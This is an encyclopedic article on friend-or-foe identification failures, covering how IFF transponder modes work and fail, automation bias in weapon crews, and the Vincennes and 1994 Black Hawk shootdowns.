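# Friend-or-foe identification failures in automated weapons and by human operators

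## How weapons crews tell friend from foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio question-and-answer system that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft and ships. An interrogator on a ship, a fighter or a missile battery sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a reply. British and American engineers built the first sets around the start of the Second World War, because the new radars could detect an approaching aircraft but not show whose it was. Its purpose is still to prevent fratricide, the military term for friendly fire.

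Despite its name, an identification friend or foe (IFF) system can't reliably identify foes. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because it can also come from an airliner, a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or a fault in the interrogator. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, concluded that such systems really identify only friends.

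The gunner of a Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, hears the result of a friend-or-foe check as beeps, none of which indicates an enemy. In the U.S. Army's *The Engagement Process*, two beeps mean a positive friend, one long beep means a possible friend, a string of short beeps means unknown, and no sound means the equipment has failed.

The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. In an invented example, 100 friendly aircraft and 2 enemy ones are flying, and 5 in 100 friends fail to reply. The crew then meets 7 silent aircraft, 5 of them friendly. With 100 enemies and 2 friends, nearly every silent aircraft is hostile, even though the equipment is the same and fails at the same rate. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that in wars where the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at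 random is probably friendly, so a missing reply probably does not justify firing.

### One challenge and one reply

The Mark XII, the American IFF protocol of the later Cold War, shows the sequence well, and its successor follows the same outline.

Identification starts with a radar echo. The combat system opens a track, a running record of the detected object's position, speed and, eventually, assigned identity. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar's and sends the challenge towards the object at 1,030 megahertz. Antennas also leak energy sideways, which can trigger transponders well off the beam. Some interrogators therefore also send a suppressor pulse in every direction except along the beam, and a transponder that receives this pulse more strongly than the challenge stays silent. The interrogator may also not be working. In June 2013, Aegis, the US Navy's radar-and-missile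 combat system, could not come online at the start of a joint test off the US East Coast because the published start-up procedure for its new interrogator was wrong, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

Next, the transponder has to receive the challenge and accept it. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that an aircraft needs antennas on its top and underside to cover every angle. In busy airspace, hundreds of challenges can reach the transponder each second and overload it. An Army lessons-learned briefing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq described this overload in earlier tests and exercises, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

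Encryption can also stop a friendly aircraft from identifying itself. A challenge in Mode 4, the encrypted part of the Mark XII, consists of four timing pulses and up to 32 pulses of coded data. The transponder ignores any challenge that does not fit its key, so that an enemy cannot trick it into revealing the aircraft. A friendly aircraft with the wrong key therefore ignores its own side's challenges too. Friendly aircraft also fail to reply when pilots turn their transponders off, as several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment they did on entering enemy airspace over Vietnam. They feared that a challenge from either side would trigger a reply and reveal them.

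The transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz. In the unencrypted modes, the reply has two framing pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. Between them are twelve time slots that each hold a pulse or nothing, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. A Mode 4 reply is only three pulses, sent after one of sixteen possible delays.

Replies from neighbouring aircraft can overlap. A 20-microsecond reply is about 6,000 metres long as it travels, and the Office of Technology Assessment took that length as the separation below which two replies overlap. This figure looks twice as large as it should be. The challenge also reaches the farther aircraft later, so its reply lags by the whole round trip, and the two replies overlap if the aircraft's distances from the interrogator differ by less than about 3,000 metres. Two fighters in formation are much closer together than that.

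The combat system then decodes the reply and attaches it to a track by matching the reply's direction with the radar beam's, so the identification is only as reliable as the track. The radar may merge the echoes of two aircraft flying close together, or lose an aircraft that passes behind a mountain. When a distinct echo reappears, the operator may have no way to tell which aircraft it came from.

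The identity must then reach whoever decides to fire. In the 2013 test, some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, the data network on which units share tracks, because the services had implemented the message standard inconsistently. Finally, the console displays the identity to the operator. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, shows friendly tracks in green, unknown in amber and hostile in red (Bertuccelli, 2004, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*). A real enemy, a wrong key, a garbled reply and a dead transponder can all appear to the operator as "unknown". Investigators partly blamed faulty IFF for the loss of a British Tornado in 2003.

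### The modes, and why Mode 5 replaced Mode 4

An IFF mode is one of several parallel forms of this exchange. A single transponder can answer in more than one of them.

| Mode | Encrypted | What a reply conveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No | A military function code |
| 3 (Mode A in civil use) | No | A code number for the individual aircraft |
| C | No | Altitude |
| 4 | Yes | That the transponder holds the right key |
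| 5 | Yes | The same, with further data on identity and position |

Civil aviation has used the same frequencies and open modes as military identification systems since the 1950s, so a warship can read an airliner's code. This also means anyone can send a Mode 3 reply, so a Stinger gunner's equipment reports one as only a "possible" friend.

According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2011), Mode 4 dates from the 1950s and its code changed once a day. An enemy could therefore record a valid challenge and rebroadcast it until the next change to make friendly transponders answer. Mode 4 also had trouble at long range and with aircraft in close formation, and its users considered it easy to jam.

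The Pentagon already knew about these problems. An earlier replacement, the Mark XV, would have changed codes as often as once a second, but the Pentagon cancelled it in December 1990 over cost and complexity, and Mode 4 stayed in use. The Mark XV would have needed at least 17,000 sets, and a cooperative system protects people only when nearly everybody on their side carries it. In December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual from the inter-service ALSA Center, still treated Mode 4 as the primary means of identifying friends and offered commanders fallback procedures for when it did not work normally.

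The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the new protocol, Mode 5, in 1995, and NATO withdrew its certification of Mode 4 on 30 June 2020. Mode 5 codes change every few seconds, so a recorded challenge becomes useless almost at once. Transponders wait for a random interval before replying, so that replies from aircraft close together no longer overlap. Mode 5 also adds a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge just before a weapon fires, which a friendly Mode 5 transponder answers even when its pilot has left it in standby. This directly addresses the problem of pilots switching off their transponders, at least for aircraft with the right equipment. In the 2013 test, however, neither Patriot nor Aegis made full use of the lethal interrogation.

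Mode 5 fixes many of the problems that can keep a friend from replying to a challenge, but a missing reply still doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. Some states outside NATO still fly with Mode 4, and a transponder with only Mode 4 cannot answer a Mode 5 challenge, so a partner's aircraft may look exactly like an unknown one.

### What it is, and whose it is

Crews have to do two things that are easily confused. They classify a track by deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a missile, and identify it by deciding whose side it is on. During the Cold War, knowing an aircraft's type was almost enough to identify it, since NATO flew NATO aircraft and the Warsaw Pact flew its own. This was no longer true by the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq owned the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting against it.

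Crews using sensors that need no cooperation from the target constantly face the problem that identifying what an aircraft is may not establish whose it is. A good radar can detect the flicker of a jet engine's spinning blades and match it to an engine type. But the commercial Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same engine, so even a perfect match can't distinguish the airliner from the military transport. Mistaking what the object is may be worse, because a crew that takes an aircraft for an incoming missile has little reason to wonder whose aircraft it is.

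The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) distinguishes positive identification, which rests on physical evidence such as an IFF reply or a look at the aircraft, from procedural identification. Procedural identification treats an aircraft as friendly because it keeps to an agreed route, height, speed or time. The Army briefing of 2003 found electronic identification to have "low reliability" and recommended the procedural method because it needs no transponder. However, the pilot and the ground crew must both know the current rules, and the pilot must be able to follow them. An enemy who watches the traffic can also learn the safe corridors, so planners have to keep moving them, and each time they do, someone may be left with the old version.

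Crews also apply one aircraft's identification to others flying with it, a practice informally called "guilt by association". This usually works, but it fails badly when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy aircraft.

Crews can also identify a target by sight, which does not depend on codes, but most modern weapons can hit targets much farther away than the crew can see. Visual recognition is also not very reliable. The Soviet-built Su-27 fighter resembles the American F-14 from head-on, and its front half looks like an F-16 from some angles.

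### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can make a false hostile error, which means treating a friendly or neutral object as an enemy, or a missed hostile error, which means treating an enemy as friendly or harmless. With the evidence fixed, reducing one generally increases the other, because silent or ambiguous tracks may be friends or enemies and the crew has to decide how certain it must be before treating one as hostile. If it requires more certainty, fewer friends die but more enemies get through.

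Where should the line go? Let *p* be the probability that the track is an enemy, *F* the cost of shooting a friend and *M* the cost of letting an enemy through. Firing carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding fire carries one of *pM*. Firing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot crew's hitting a friendly aircraft could lead to fewer than ten deaths, and letting a missile through possibly thousands. If the figures are 10 and 1,000 deaths, the crew minimises expected deaths by firing whenever the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. The crew should then fire at something that is 99 per cent likely to be a friend, which hardly anyone would defend. The formula leaves out a lot, including whether the interceptor would hit, whether another battery could try, and what shooting down allies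 does to a coalition, but it shows how fear of one kind of error can outweigh concern about the other.

Rules of engagement are commanders' orders on when a crew may fire. An aircraft carrier is a single, extremely valuable target, so the US Navy's wartime rule was that an approaching aircraft had to prove itself friendly or at least harmless. Crews defending a wide area with several layers of fighters and missiles behind them can instead presume an aircraft is friendly until it is shown to be hostile, because the next layer can still stop an enemy they let through. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were under a standing order not to fire at aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft, despite numerous violations of the Army's air defence areas, but they also played essentially no part in defence against aircraft.

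Under pressure, crews change how readily they judge an aircraft hostile, whatever their orders say. In air-defence training, crews of the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often, because a jet is very close before they can shoot. Gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Only better evidence, or more time to gather it, can reduce attacks on friends and missed enemies at the same time.

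### Who decides to fire

A weapon in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. Under defined conditions, Phalanx (a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range), Aegis and Patriot can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out.

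Patriot has a setting for identification, automatic or manual, that is separate from its firing mode, according to the U.S. Army's manual FM 44-15-1. A crew can therefore control firing while software decides which tracks are hostile. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes how the computer determines which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them. It presents the result, then either carries out the engagements or waits for the command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can cause errors in both directions, including attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy.

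The usual argument for automatic mode is that crews have little time. Bertuccelli allowed about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for a Patriot crew to verify the launch, the likely impact point and the target's identity, and 20 more to prepare the interceptor. One of Iraq's shorter-range missiles flew for three to four minutes. A human check just about fits into that time if there is only one missile and the interceptor can still reach it, but it may not if several arrive at once.

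Even a crew with time to check a machine's output may not check it well. Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Experience does not always prevent it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites 1998 work by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone than novices to errors of omission, meaning they missed problems the machine did not flag. Breaking Defense quoted John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as writing that automation in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

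A crew that has ten seconds to decide and accepts an identification from a usually correct machine may be acting sensibly and still kill friendly forces. Calling that bias requires knowing how reliable the machine was and what else the crew could have checked.

"Human error" and "machine error" therefore differ only in degree. People choose the automatic mode, load the keys, draw the safe corridors and write the criteria that software uses to classify a track as hostile. Crews who fire by hand mostly judge symbols that a computer has built from radar echoes and radio pulses. Even a Stinger gunner, who can see the aircraft in his sight, may have relied on radar to find it, and he listens for the beeps before he fires.

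## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's position, height and transponder replies on tape second by second, so investigators could compare this data with what the crew reported.

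Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His superiors General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attached their own comments. The three officers did not always agree. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, ran a separate inquiry.

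### What the crew expected

American warships escorted tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. In May 1987 Iraq attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Pentagon then told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 18 April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle with US forces. Iran moved at least one F-14 there in late June, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

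Bandar Abbas was also a civilian airport, with ten airline flights scheduled for 3 July. Fogarty's team logged only one F-14 patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, so an aircraft leaving the airfield was much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. But the crew had reasons to consider an F-14 more likely than usual. Their ship was in a gun battle, and fighters had joined the last one. The F-14 patrols of the previous two days had also begun at about 07:00 Greenwich time, and Flight 655 took off at 06:47.

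The crew's orders also encouraged suspicion. They had to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing, except against an aircraft that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Under standing guidance, the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so an airliner's normal behaviour did little to show that it was harmless.

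### Seven minutes

Iranian small boats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes at about 06:15 Greenwich time. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed in and opened fire on the boats at 06:43. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The cruiser's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labeled it "assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track appeared.

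At about 06:50 the supervisor reported a Mode 2 reply, a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. The air-warfare adviser beside Captain Will Rogers told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable data link to check the identification himself.

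Meanwhile, a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The crew turned the cruiser hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun aimed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks and consoles. One officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers held fire at 20 miles, partly because his crew had picked up no fighter radar. He then heard that the aircraft was speeding up and descending towards the ship. At 06:54:05, he turned the firing key. The ship launched two missiles 17 seconds later, and they hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet. Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds and had spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

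### A reply from the wrong place

Flight 655 sent the civilian-style Mode 3 code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit. The Mode 2 reply, code 1100, must have come from another source, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with that mode.

The ship had two ways of showing IFF replies. Aegis matched them to tracks automatically, and its tapes contain only code 6760 for the airliner. The identification supervisor also had a separate display, the Remote Control Indicator, which showed replies from one chosen area, called the "read gate". He selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, which placed the gate near the airfield. The track's symbol then moved towards the ship, but an operator had to move the gate by hand, and the supervisor left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. During that time, he was looking at the airliner's symbol while his indicator showed replies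 from several miles behind it.

A military aircraft on the ground could have sent code 1100. Its signal would usually be hard to receive on a ship more than 40 miles away, but that morning's weather had formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio waves past the horizon. F-4s, an F-14 and a C-130 transport were possible sources.

The data support the account of the misplaced gate, but no one established which aircraft replied. Crist called a parked military aircraft a plausible source but said no one could verify it. Fogarty also noted that the C-130, which took off at about the time of the missile launch, was sending Mode 1 code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode 2 code 1100.

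Crowe did not think the error was critical. In his comments, which also appear in the US Department of Defense's archive copy, he pointed out that an attacker could reply in Mode 3 or not at all, as Iranian F-4s had done in April. Even without the Mode 2 report, Rogers would have had to treat the track as an assumed enemy. Crowe was right about the rules, but his argument leaves out the report's effect on the crew. Crist wrote that from the moment of the report, the men handling the air picture were convinced they were tracking an F-14, although the Mode 2 reply never reappeared. They addressed later warnings to an "Iranian F-14" and interpreted each new piece of information on that assumption.

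### A climb reported as a descent

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Several crew members remembered the opposite.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the ship's tapes (feet) | Height a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 (launch) | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

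The crew's radio warnings, which the ship recorded, agree with the tapes. Operators read out heights of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet as the aircraft approached. One crew member later testified that it began to descend when it was between 25 and 20 miles away, while his shipmates were broadcasting that it was higher than before.

The reports of a descent that reached Rogers came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date. He spoke on an internal circuit that is not on the US Department of Defense's list of recorded circuits, so what he said is known only from testimony. According to Crowe, the coordinator's information was correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began reporting a falling altitude, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Three others supported him, but Crowe doubted that they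 had all reached that view independently.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap. They arrived after the formal hearings had closed and suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who already believes one version of events unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was certain he was watching an F-14 on its way to attack. An attacking aircraft would dive and speed up, so he may have perceived and reported that. Fogarty adopted the idea cautiously, writing that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

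This explanation is plausible, but it came after the event and is hard to test. Fogarty also suggested two simpler ones. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken the numbers for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his screen. Faulty memory explains some of the other discrepancies. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea.

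A mix-up of track numbers may also have contributed. Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides had given it. The British destroyer HMS Manchester then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. At about 06:52 an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. The crew later reported the "F-14" at 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131. Someone could still have looked up 4474, though the similar speeds could be a coincidence.

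Nobody caught the wrong reports, whatever their cause. The coordinator thought that the officer running the ship's air defence was inexperienced, so he took the lead himself. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, but that officer also had to handle the radio link to the task force. A glance at his console would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing, but he told the investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis of June 1992 listed in The Black Vault's archive of declassified documents, offered organisation and context as an alternative to the emphasis on stress. The two explanations are compatible, because stress may explain why one man made a mistake, while the seating plan helps explain why it reached the captain unchecked.

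### Was the machine right?

People often say that the ship's computers were right and the crew was wrong, which is true of the airliner's altitude and transponder code. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers.

But Aegis never classified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe stressed that the system could not identify an aircraft's type and that its sensors gave no clear sign that this one wasn't an F-14. A Mode 3 reply didn't prove that an aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3 and sometimes flew along airline routes. People had entered the only identities in the computer, first "assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Crist wrote that entering the second label turned it into "a positive, authoritative identification". An automatic weapon working from the same labels and orders would probably have fired too, which is relevant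 to the argument that machines would avoid such errors.

The displays also made the mistakes easier to make and harder to notice. The four large screens, which Rogers and his senior officers used most, could not show altitude. It appeared as a number on each operator's small read-out, so checking whether an aircraft was climbing meant comparing successive readings. Rogers generally left those read-outs to his operators. The 20-mile-wide airway appeared as a single line on the adviser's screen. Flight 655 was between 3 and 4 miles from the centreline, well inside the airway, but Rogers took that distance as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

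The controls also caused trouble. The officer running air defence repeatedly pressed "engage" when the console required him to select a weapon. Another operator requested radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times before the system accepted the request.

Fogarty and Crowe both found that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended changing the design. Fogarty wanted altitude shown on the large screens and a read gate that followed the selected track. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

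Crist and Crowe differed on whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have decided the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still attack. Crist's case is slightly stronger. Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, when he believed the aircraft was an F-14, so he was willing to wait for more evidence. But his defences became less effective inside 10 miles, and a report of a climb might have delayed his decision to fire by only a few seconds.

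The crew of Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, did better with much the same data. They saw the aircraft climbing and sending a Mode 3 code, and two of them judged it to be an airliner on what US crews called the "Haj" route. Their captain decided it was no threat to his ship, given its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. However, the airliner was not flying straight at Sides, and Sides was not in a gunfight. The officer directing the frigate's weapons did not remember hearing the "Haj" assessment, and nobody on Sides stopped Vincennes from firing.

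### Iran's objections and the American replies

The first American account was wrong on the main points. On the day of the shooting, President Reagan called it a "proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe initially described an aircraft flying at over 500 miles an hour, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them. Crowe's figures for speed and height match the cruiser's own report after the shooting, which gave 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour) and 7,800 feet, descending. The crew's errors had passed up the chain of command and reached the public before anyone examined the tapes.

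Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. In its pleading, it argued that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace, over Iran's own waters. Fogarty found that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, although the crew's warnings described the ship as being in international waters. The American rules of engagement allowed a captain to pursue attackers into such waters while they remained an imminent threat. This answers whether Rogers followed his orders, but not Iran's complaint about where the airliner was.

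American ships sent nine warnings, but these were weaker than their number suggests. Vincennes sent five on the military distress frequency, although the task force's own briefing said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four went out on the international distress frequency, three from Vincennes and one from Sides. *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that ICAO investigators found only one request for identification specifically coded for Flight 655. They also found that Vincennes could not listen to the airliner's conversations with air traffic controllers, which might have identified it. American ships in the area had a single radio for the civilian band, and they kept it on the distress frequency.

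Crowe called the pilots' failure to monitor that frequency "significantly negligent", but Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with take-off and two sets of controllers to listen to it. He also thought the wording of the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. According to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), ICAO found the pilots properly qualified and saw no sign that they were physically or mentally unfit. Even if they should have been listening, their silence was poor evidence of hostile intent, because the Navy had given them so little chance to recognise that the warnings were meant for them.

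Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its boats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner take off towards it. Fogarty said only that Iran had to share the responsibility. He found that the control tower had not warned the flight about the battle, though it had passed on such warnings before. This criticism is fair, but it does not explain why Vincennes misidentified the airliner. Iran's representative at ICAO said that the agency's decision on the case would pave the way for more such violence.

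Fogarty's independence is also open to question, because he was Central Command's director of policy and plans and reported to Crist, whose subordinate had approved the engagement. His analysis of the tapes is still credible, partly because it embarrassed the Navy, but his conclusion that nobody had been negligent deserves more caution. Crist had wanted to censure one officer, but Crowe objected and the defence secretary withdrew the censure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the officer at fault had passed information to Rogers without adequately checking it. Some of the crew later received medals, and as of 2018 the United States had not formally apologised, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018).

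Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, while Crist moved to correct the instruction that classified every radar track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty also wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because a ship's crew would be unlikely to consider an aircraft at that height a threat. Flight 655 was cleared to only 14,000 feet.

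## The Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. It remains the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*.

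The F-15 pilots were flying in clear weather and, unlike the crew of Vincennes, were not in a fight. They also had support from an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft, and that crew knew Black Hawks were in the area.

An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses, and its president, Major General James Andrus, added his own opinion on the causes. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, checked the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). The printed edition, *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, includes Andrus's opinion. What the pilots saw is harder to establish. Leveson, Allen and Storey point out in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit recorder and that both pilots later testified while facing possible charges of negligent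 homicide.

### What the pilots expected to find

Since 1991, the United States and its allies had barred Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds living there. Each day, fighters first searched this no-fly zone with radar, and under the written rules no other allied aircraft could enter until the fighters had finished. Army helicopters were officially exempt because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq where the Army had its forward headquarters.

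Nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exception. The daily flight order listed the Black Hawks but gave their times only as "as required". The F-16 pilots did receive the helicopters' schedule, because their squadron leader had made a special effort to get it. His pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron leader had not asked for the schedule.

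The pilots therefore believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. If that had been true, any helicopter they found would have been foreign, whatever their IFF equipment showed.

The Black Hawks reported entering the zone at 09:21 local time and left Zakhu at 09:54, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*. They were going deeper into Iraq than usual to introduce a new commander to United Nations and Kurdish representatives. The F-15s entered at 10:20. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar detected a slow, low-flying object.

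### A wrong code and a brief reply

The lead pilot first challenged the contact in the unencrypted Mode 1. Aircraft in the operation used Mode 1 code 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the no-fly zone, and the Black Hawks were still sending 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that no one had ever told them it was wrong.

GAO found that Andrus was mistaken when he concluded that the F-15s received no Mode 1 reply because of the wrong code. An Air Force task force had studied the settings the lead pilot described in his testimony and found that, on some of his attempts, his equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. (Leveson and her co-authors say this finding is about Mode 4, but it concerns the unencrypted modes.) The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the same time, so at least one transponder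 was working. Nobody has explained why the fighters did not display the replies.

The pilots also departed from the written order, which named Modes 2 and 4 as the main means of identifying friends. The lead pilot's preflight briefing specified Modes 1 and 4 instead. The Black Hawks were sending the correct codes in Mode 2 but not in Mode 1. A Mode 2 check might still have failed, because whatever blocked the Mode 1 replies could also have blocked Mode 2 replies.

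The lead pilot then tried the encrypted Mode 4. The display showed a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing for the remaining four or five seconds. He tried again and got no reply. His wingman tried once and also got none. On the day of the shooting, the lead pilot reported a positive Mode 4 result. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and called it an "anomaly" in his equipment.

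Andrus listed five possible reasons for the missing replies:

- both pilots had selected the wrong interrogation mode;
- both fighters' interrogators had mishandled the signals;
- both helicopters carried wrongly loaded codes;
- replies from the two helicopters, flying close together, had garbled each other;
- mountains had intermittently blocked the line of sight.

Garbling or terrain could explain a reply that appears and then vanishes. Wrongly loaded codes do not explain it well, because a transponder with the wrong key should not answer at all. The Army's commander in Europe also objected that the board had no evidence that the codes were loaded wrongly. The wingman's equipment may also have been at fault. It could not display Mode 4 replies in a test a few days after the shooting, although laboratories later found no problem that would have affected its performance.

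The pilots acted on the missing replies, which seemed to indicate an enemy, and dismissed the one-second reply, the only result that indicated a friend. That reply could have been noise, but the missing replies were also poor evidence.

### What the radar crew knew

On the AWACS, an en route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, and another controller handled aircraft inside it. The Black Hawks stayed with the en route controller even after crossing the border. They normally flew only a few miles into the zone, so handing them over and back had probably come to seem inefficient. They also stayed on the en route radio frequency and could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing an unknown contact. Changing frequency alone would not have let them hear the pilots, because the fighters used jam-resistant radios that the helicopters lacked.

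When the helicopters left Zakhu, their pilots told the en route controller they were bound for "Lima", the code name for the town of Irbil. He did not know which town this was and did not look it up. According to Leveson and colleagues, he thought they would stay near the border.

The helicopters then flew among mountains, which blocked their signals. The AWACS computer kept moving their track across the screens at its last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter. A surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the stray symbol, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds without an answer. The crew removed the symbol, which was their own reminder that the helicopters were there. The senior director later explained that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground were watching the same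 symbols by data link, and the crew did not want to send them an inaccurate picture.

The F-15 pilots twice reported an unknown contact to the AWACS. The first time, a controller replied that he had nothing at that position. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention friendly helicopters. The AWACS tapes show that IFF replies from the Black Hawks began to reappear about seven minutes before the shooting. They became more frequent for three minutes and then continued without a break for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

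Accounts differ on how much the controllers understood. US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq* quotes a July 1994 New York Times article reporting that some controllers knew the helicopters were American. Andrus wrote that the controllers knew the Black Hawks had left Zakhu, but he found no evidence that they had recognised or acted on the friendly replies near the F-15s' contact.

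The crew was badly prepared. It had arrived in the region three days earlier and was flying its first mission there, according to Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*. The mission commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The crew had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, and its list of friendly aircraft left out the Black Hawks. Two experienced staff were on board to help the newcomers, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area.

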